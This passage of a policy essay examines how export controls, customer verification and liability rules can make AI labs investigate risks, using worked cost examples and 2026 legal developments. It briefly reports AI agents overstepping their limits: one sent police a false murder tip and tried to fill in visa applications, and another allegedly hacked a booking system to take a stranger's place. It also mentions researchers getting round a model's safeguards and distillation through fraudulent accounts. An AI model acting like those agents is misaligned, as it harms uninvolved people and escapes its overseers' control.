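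It has instead put the burden on people who sell or hold chips. BIS (2025) warned exporters in May 2025 that they might need a licence if they knew that a foreign cloud company would use American chips to train models for Chinese parties and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A broader rule took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

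Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The threshold is 12 million points on the government's scale of chip performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips, which score about 15,800 each. Connected data centres count together, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work between them.

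Suppose a distributor sells 5,000 chips to a data centre in Japan, and a Chinese company's subsidiary later rents 1,000 of them. The distributor may have known nothing about the tenant and had no duty to ask unless there were red flags. But the rule also covers later changes in use, regardless of who holds the chips. The data centre, which knows its tenants, would therefore need a licence. This makes ignorance less useful, because the company that deals directly with the customer has its own duty.

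### What labs check themselves

Labs have introduced some checks voluntarily. In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations to verify themselves before using some of its advanced models through the API. A representative had to show a government identity document, and one document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. In February 2026 the company added Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives verified security professionals fuller use of its models for defensive work. Since September 2025 Anthropic has barred companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions, such as China.

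Labs choose customers individually for their strongest models. In June 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, went on general sale. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that OpenAI, at the administration's request, also temporarily limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government had approved.

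These programmes establish some facts much better than others:

| Fact | What a lab can check | What it largely has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The person opening the account | An identity document | Whether that person is acting for someone else |
| The organisation | Its registration and website | Who ultimately owns it |
| The purpose | Whether it fits the customer's business and traffic | What happens to the output |
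| The people who use the product | The customer's access controls | Who is typing |

A lab that hosts its own model can check a customer's purpose better than a bank can. The bank can see that the car exporter received $8,000, but not whether it sold a car. The lab can notice that a customer who said it wanted help writing advertisements is looking for flaws in a power company's software. But if the customer said it was a security firm, its requests may look the same whether or not the power company hired it, so the lab would have to ask for the contract. If the lab doesn't keep conversations, it can compare the customer's stated purpose only with the results of its automatic filters.

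Most of these checks deal with hackers, rivals and foreign governments, which a lab has its own reasons to guard against. A lab wouldn't learn from them that a hospital is ranking patients by their draft notes. It has less reason to ask about uses like that, since the answers could cost it revenue, so a legal duty to ask would make the most difference for these uses.

### The order of June 12

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real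 time.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed that this justified a recall. It found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. It also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government allowed Mythos 5 to return to some American organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30.

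Better identity checks at sign-up would have helped only partly. Anthropic had itself chosen the customers for Mythos 5 but still had to withdraw the model from all of them. A lab's contract may be with a hospital in Ohio, for example, and that hospital may employ a German nurse. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that requests may also come from internal software or from AI agents acting for employees in several countries. To comply without a shutdown, Anthropic would have needed each customer to know the nationality of everyone whose work could reach the model and to immediately block anyone not allowed to use it.

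The order also reversed the usual incentive not to know. A lab that doesn't know whether a hospital ranks its patients can keep selling to the hospital, but Anthropic had to stop selling because it didn't know who was foreign, much as under REACH's "no data, no market" rule. Labs that expect more such orders now have a commercial reason to collect data on nationality, although nationality is a very poor indicator of whether someone is dangerous.

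### Thousands of accounts

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web. Distillation, which means training one model on the output of a stronger one, is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as standard practice in talks that July.

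In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in distillation campaigns. Some of the traffic came through commercial proxy services, which resell access to people in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. These figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the dispute.

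The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. A lab that examined each account separately might therefore see nothing odd. It would have to notice that thousands of accounts shared payment methods, timing or types of question, much as Clio's summaries exposed a spam network that was not visible in any single conversation.

An identity check would make this kind of campaign more expensive, since 24,000 accounts would need 24,000 plausible personal or company identities. But such identities can be bought. For *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies. In almost half of the replies, the firm didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for none at all. A lab that checks only a company's registration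 may therefore be relying on a firm that never verified its customer's identity.

After the February findings, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which fraudsters had often exploited. Labs do investigate customers when the labs themselves are harmed. A lab bears nearly all the losses from distillation but only a small part of the losses from an invented dose, as in the first worked example.

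### Resellers, small firms and private users

A lab that sells to the notes company doesn't deal directly with the hospitals. It could require the notes company to check them, as the 2024 cloud proposal would have required of foreign resellers. FinCEN's November proposal would let banks rely on outside sources for some checks but keep the banks responsible for the result, according to *FinCEN CDD Proposal*, FinCrime Institute's guide for compliance officers. Under the same rule, a lab couldn't excuse a bad check because a reseller had made it. The lab would have good reason to inspect its resellers' work, but also to deal only with large resellers.

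Many AI startups would look suspicious under the export guidance, because one of its red flags is a customer with "little or no business background", which describes almost any new software company. A lab could confirm the founders' identities cheaply, but fully investigating ownership and purpose might cost more than a small developer pays the lab in a year. It makes more sense to give such a firm access to ordinary models after a light check, and to reserve the full investigation for models that could do unusual damage. Egan and Heim have the same aim in setting a threshold that leaves out developers who aren't working at the frontier.

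For individual users, the main drawback is the loss of privacy. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and governments they fear, and many would ask less if they first had to show a passport. Stored documents can also leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained about 70,000 users' identity photos from a contractor. An outside verifier could tell the lab only that a user has passed, but the verifier would still have to see the document.

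### Models without customers

The developer of an open-weights model can't run any of these checks on people who download it from a public site. Fast Company compares the June order with Moonshot's release of the full weights of its Kimi K3 model a few weeks later. People whom a lab turns away, or who don't want to identify themselves, can use an open model instead. The lab's checks still delay misuse while open models lack a dangerous ability that closed models have, though distillation can shorten that delay by passing some of a closed model's abilities to an open one. Once an open model has the same ability, the checks mostly inconvenience honest customers.

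A government could still require companies that rent out chips to check their customers. These checks work best for training, which needs a great many chips. Egan and Heim excluded running finished models from their proposal. A single server with eight H100s can run many open models, but it has about 1% of the computing power at which the November 2026 rule begins. Someone who owns such a server doesn't need to rent chips, so these checks wouldn't apply to them.

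## Liability rules that penalise a failure to investigate

Know-your-customer rules make a company ask questions before anyone is hurt, while liability rules apply afterwards, when a court can ask why a lab didn't know about a flaw and make the lab pay. A lab that expects this has a reason to look for flaws, and the earlier worked example shows how strong that reason is under different rules. In that example, a model has a 20% chance of a flaw that causes harm of 100. A test costs 2 and a fix costs 30, so a provider that tests the model and fixes any flaw it finds pays 8 on average.

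### Treating a company as if it had looked

American rules on dangerous consumer products already rely on constructive knowledge. A manufacturer must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The Commission treats the manufacturer as knowing whatever it would have learned by checking complaints with due care. A toaster maker that leaves a dozen emails about fires unopened is therefore no better off than one that reads them. The Commission doesn't have to show that the company avoided the truth on purpose, which a wilful blindness standard would require.

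Suppose AI law treated a provider that hadn't tested as if it knew what the test would have shown, and made it pay for the harm. If courts do this with probability q, a provider that doesn't test expects to pay 0.2 × q × 100 = 20q. The provider therefore tests if it thinks q is above 40%, because 20q then exceeds 8.

The size of the payment matters just as much. The Commission's fines are capped at about $17 million for a related series of violations. If the harm of 100 represents $100 million, even a provider certain to receive the maximum fine would expect to pay only 0.2 × 17 = $3.4 million, so it wouldn't test. The rule has to make the provider compensate victims as well, or impose much larger fines.

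Consumer-product cases usually begin with complaints. Peloton, an exercise company, paid about $19 million in 2023, mostly for reporting too late that its treadmill could pull people underneath. By the time it told the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, it had more than 150 reports of such incidents, including one of a child's death. An AI lab may have no complaints to check, especially if it makes them hard to send. A court would then have to decide which tests a careful lab runs, and if no lab runs a particular test, each can argue that the others don't run it either. American judges can reject that defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tugs carried them.

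A lab can also abuse the rule by running hundreds of cheap tests to have something to show a jury. It has an incentive to do this because, after a patient has died, the test that would have caught the error looks obvious in hindsight.

US senators considered a weaker trigger in September 2026. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported on talks about making companies responsible for designing safe AI products. If the duty covered only "known" risks, as the headline suggests, a lab that had never tested would have no known risks to mitigate. Days later, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) described a power for the commerce secretary to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This would be much better, since a lab that hadn't tested would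 have little proof to send. But the draft would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) found the negotiators divided over how far to go.

### Making developers pay whatever they knew

Under strict liability, a provider that has to pay for all the harm will test its model, as the first example showed. The law professor Gabriel Weil favours this rule for frontier AI because he thinks negligence law will let developers escape liability. Ramakrishnan defends negligence and responds to Weil's argument.

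Weil argues that negligence depends on whether there was a precaution the defendant should have taken. If a model does harm through behaviour that current science can't predict or prevent, there may be no such precaution. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model at all can be negligent when the remaining risk is too high. He searched the lawsuits and found no AI developer that had defended itself by arguing that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

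Weil's argument about causation is stronger. A victim who proves that the lab should have tested must also prove that the test would have prevented the injury. Suppose the test catches the flaw only 45% of the time. It is still worth running, because it brings the total expected cost down from 20 to 15.7:

- the test: 2
- the fix, when the test finds a flaw: 0.2 × 0.45 × 30 = 2.7
- the harm from flaws it misses: 0.2 × 0.55 × 100 = 11

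No victim can show that a test the provider skipped would more likely than not have prevented the harm. A provider that never tests could therefore win every negligence case, while strict liability would lead it to test.

Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax this requirement. He cites *Zuchowicz v. United States*, in which a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital told her to take twice the maximum dose of a drug. The appeals court held that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and an accident of that kind happens, a court may infer that the act caused it. The same reasoning would help a patient injured by an invented dose, but judges don't have to apply it, so Weil's concern remains.

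Ramakrishnan's own objection is that strict liability makes it more expensive for a lab to hold evidence of causation. A lab that tested properly and fixed what it found can admit that its model injured someone and still win under negligence, but under strict liability that admission would lose it the case. The earlier variant of the example shows this effect: the fix prevents three-quarters of the harm, and victims can prove 60% of their cases without a test but all of them with the record a test leaves.

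| Rule | Provider expects to pay without a test | Provider expects to pay with a test |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 12 | 13 |
| Negligence, if the court asks whether it should have tested | 9 | 8 |
| Negligence, if the court asks only what it knew | 0 | 8 |

The figure of 9 is 60% of the harm that testing would have prevented. Only the negligence rule in the middle row leads the provider to test. Ramakrishnan's objection is therefore sound, but his preferred rule works only if courts combine it with constructive knowledge.

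Harm caused by an AI agent may come to light only if the company searches its own records. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) describes an Anthropic research agent that tried to fill in US visa applications and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. Anthropic apparently discovered both incidents months later by searching old logs, and then told the governments concerned. If the tip had led to a wrongful arrest, the suspect might never have connected it with Anthropic. Strict liability would have made the company liable, but would also have given it a reason not to search the logs. The White House then ordered frontier labs to disclose any "known" incidents of this kind, which requires nothing of a lab that hasn't searched.

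Strict liability also gives developers too little reason to invest in safety when the potential harm exceeds their assets. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer worth $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk of that harm, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1%. Because the developer can't lose more than $5 billion, its expected total costs under strict liability, including the programme, are $60 million, $75 million and $205 million respectively. It therefore chooses the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is by far the best for society.

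Negligence would give this developer a significant incentive to choose a better programme, as Ramakrishnan thinks, but only if the court does not demand too much. If the advanced programme is enough to avoid liability, it costs the developer $50 million in all and is a better choice than the basic one. If only the comprehensive programme is enough, the developer does better to spend $10 million and risk bankruptcy, so a stricter standard would lead to less safety.

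Members of Congress have moved towards broader liability. In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models.

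The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. The November 19 announcement of its outline emphasises safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The discussion draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). An Australian case suggests what this might cover. A man asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else (Axios, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). The user presumably did not intend the hack, so under the draft the person who lost the place could probably seek compensation from the model's developer, whichever company had built the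 agent.

The SAFE AI Act would reduce the problem of missing evidence by putting government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. A company therefore couldn't stay ignorant simply by not testing. Most of the bill wouldn't take effect until 18 months after it became law.

Developers could avoid some strict liability by publishing a model's weights, which makes it harder to prove which model caused the harm. In a statement to the US Senate, Mackenzie Arnold warned that developers could avoid penalties for letting weights be stolen in the same way, since published weights can't be stolen. Kahn writes that strict liability could instead curtail open models, and that it might push labs into their customers' markets. A lab that has to pay for every dose its model invents may prefer to sell its own clinical notes tool, which it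 can monitor, and stop supplying the notes company. The lab would then know more about hospitals, but hospitals would have fewer suppliers.

### Extra damages for missing evidence

If a company saves money by not investigating, because victims then can't prove their cases, the law can increase the damages in cases they do prove. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages when a developer loses a lawsuit and either didn't discover and disclose the harmful incident or didn't take reasonable steps to do so. A developer could also owe extra damages if it hadn't hired competent, credibly independent outsiders to look for that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, its directors and officers, who now rarely pay anything, could be personally liable for the same failure.

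In the first example, a strictly liable provider whose victims prove only 30% of their cases expects to pay 6 and doesn't test. If a court adds 50% to the damages because the provider never tested, it expects to pay 9, so it tests. The increase must be larger when victims prove fewer cases. If they win only 10% of the time, the provider expects to pay 2, and damages would have to be more than four times the harm to make it test. The rule is therefore weakest for slow, hidden injuries, where Wagner found that ignorance protects companies best.

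A lab could abuse the rule by hiring outsiders who won't embarrass it. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the frontier labs founded and staff many of the leading testing organisations, and may still own shares in the labs. A lab could choose a respected evaluator, give it a narrow question and two weeks, and later tell a jury that independent experts had examined the model. Courts would have to ask what the evaluator was allowed to examine. The question will soon matter outside court as well. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

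The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, takes a different approach. It makes manufacturers liable without fault for defective products, including software that customers use over the internet. An injured patient who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect or its role in the injury is likely. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

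If the presumptions raised victims' chance of winning from 30% to 60%, the provider's expected cost without a test would rise from 6 to 12, so it would test. But a disclosure order covers only evidence the company has. A lab that never measured invented doses can truthfully say it has no results, and a court may not treat that as a refusal. The presumption about broken safety rules helps in that case only if another law requires the test, so the directive works much better alongside a duty to investigate.

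The directive also lets the patient sue the lab, the notes company or both if the lab's model is a component that makes the notes tool defective, and each is liable for the full amount. The lab avoids liability if it proves that the fault lay in the design of the notes tool or in the notes company's instructions to the lab. It would struggle to prove that without having tested its own model, so this defence gives it a reason to test. Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered at the time. This depends on the best scientific knowledge available, not on what the company knew, so a lab can't rely on its own ignorance of a flaw it could have found.

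The directive mainly covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property or data, so a job applicant ranked unfairly by an employer's AI can't claim under it. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made evidence easier to get in some such cases, but the Commission decided in 2025 to withdraw it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the resulting gaps and the case for a new attempt.

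Rules about missing evidence also fail if a company can lawfully delete the evidence before anyone asks for it. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that American state laws require labs to report certain incidents but don't specify what they must then investigate or which records they must keep. A lab could file a short report on time and let the logs expire. Requiring labs to keep the logs and the exact model version after an incident would cost little and would make every rule in this section harder to evade.

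### Protecting companies that look

A government can also encourage companies to investigate by reducing the penalties for violations they find and report themselves. Under a US Environmental Protection Agency policy in place since 1995, a company that finds a violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly can avoid the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was. EPA can still take back any money the company saved by breaking the law, and the policy excludes violations that caused serious harm. The policy is permanent, unlike the one-off amnesty for unreported chemical studies in 1991.

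In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), the legal scholar Jodi Short and the business scholar Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report their own environmental violations if regulators had recently inspected them, had taken enforcement action against them, or offered immunity for self-reported violations. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), they found that facilities that reported themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also inspected these facilities less often, which the improvement seemed to justify.

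Other results are less encouraging. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the violations companies reported under the policy were mostly minor. A company could report late paperwork, earn a reputation for honesty and receive fewer inspections of its emissions. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) found that companies were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators watched them closely. None of this research concerns AI, but it suggests that regulators who offer leniency also need to carry out inspections.

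The worked example also shows that waiving fines for reported flaws gives the provider no reason to test if the law requires it to fix only the flaws it knows about. Protection helps when the provider already faces liability and fears that its test records will be used against it in court. In the variant where the record raised the cost of testing to 13, keeping test results out of court would bring it back to 11, less than the 12 the provider expects to pay without a test. The provider would then test, but some injured people would lose the evidence they need.

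A safe harbour from liability, like the one copyright law gives hosts, would go further. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect developers from liability for disasters such as the death or serious injury of 100 people. The protection would apply only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Anthropic backed an opposing bill, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026).

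SB 3444's conditions are easy to abuse. Since recklessness usually requires knowledge, a lab that hasn't looked for the risk is less likely to be reckless. It would have to publish a report, but the report could describe an easy test. Suppose a test costs 0.5 and never finds anything. If running it and publishing the result secures the safe harbour, the lab pays 0.5 and leaves others with an expected harm of 20. A safe harbour can encourage real testing only if someone other than the lab sets the standard for the tests. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found the same gap in a frontier developer's policy blueprint, which accepted liability for severe harms with "no blanket safe harbor" but left the legal standard for others to work out.

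Protection for outside researchers is harder for a lab to exploit. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith or suspend their accounts. Companies' terms often ban what such tests require, such as trying to get a model to produce dangerous answers. A researcher who emails a lab about a flaw gives the lab actual knowledge of it, whether or not the lab wanted to know. The promise needs conditions because attackers could claim to be researchers. But if the lab alone decides who acted in good faith, it can exclude its critics, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent reviewers handle access and appeals.

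### Contracts that move the bill

A lab may be liable to a patient and still arrange for someone else to pay. Under an indemnity, the notes company promises to reimburse the lab for claims arising from its product. Under a liability cap, the notes company can't recover more than a fixed sum from the lab, often about a year's fees. The campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) accuses frontier developers of using such contracts to push liability onto small firms that can do little to test or fix the model. It proposes strict liability for catastrophic harm.

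An indemnity protects the lab only up to the amount that the company giving it can pay. Suppose the lab is strictly liable and victims can prove everything. If the notes company has assets of 25, the lab can recover 25 but must pay the other 75 itself. Without a test, it expects to lose 0.2 × 75 = 15, which is more than the 8 that testing would cost it, so it tests. The indemnity removes its reason to test only if the notes company and its insurers can pay more than 60. Indemnities from startups therefore weaken these rules less than indemnities from large hospital groups do. A large customer has its own reason to demand a test, but it may be unable to check that the lab really ran one.

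Liability caps matter most where victims can't sue the lab directly. Victims then have to sue the notes company, which may go bankrupt after paying 25 and can recover only a year's fees from the lab. Where victims can also sue the lab, as under the EU directive, the cap doesn't protect the lab from their claims.

The law generally protects the victim's claim but lets the companies decide between themselves who pays. The EU directive forbids contracts that limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, but it doesn't forbid indemnities between companies. It also lets a manufacturer that uses a small firm's software as a component agree not to seek reimbursement from that firm. English law has made the same distinction. In *Thompson v. T. Lohan* (1987), a driver supplied with a hired excavator negligently killed a man. The Court of Appeal let the excavator's owner recover the damages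 from the company that had hired it, because the contract provided for this and the man's widow had still been paid.

That reasoning makes sense if liability is only meant to compensate the widow. If it is also meant to make the owner train its drivers, or a lab test its models, the contract can defeat that purpose. According to JD Supra's *Emerging Legal Challenges*, the AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill of 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court. It would also restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, though lawyers would no doubt dispute which limits are unreasonable.

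A narrower rule could let companies share the cost of ordinary compensation but forbid a lab from passing on extra damages for its own failure to investigate. California and New York already bar insurers from covering punitive damages, for a similar reason. The notes company could still agree to pay for errors caused by its own instructions, but the lab would have to pay the penalty for skipping a test that only it could run.
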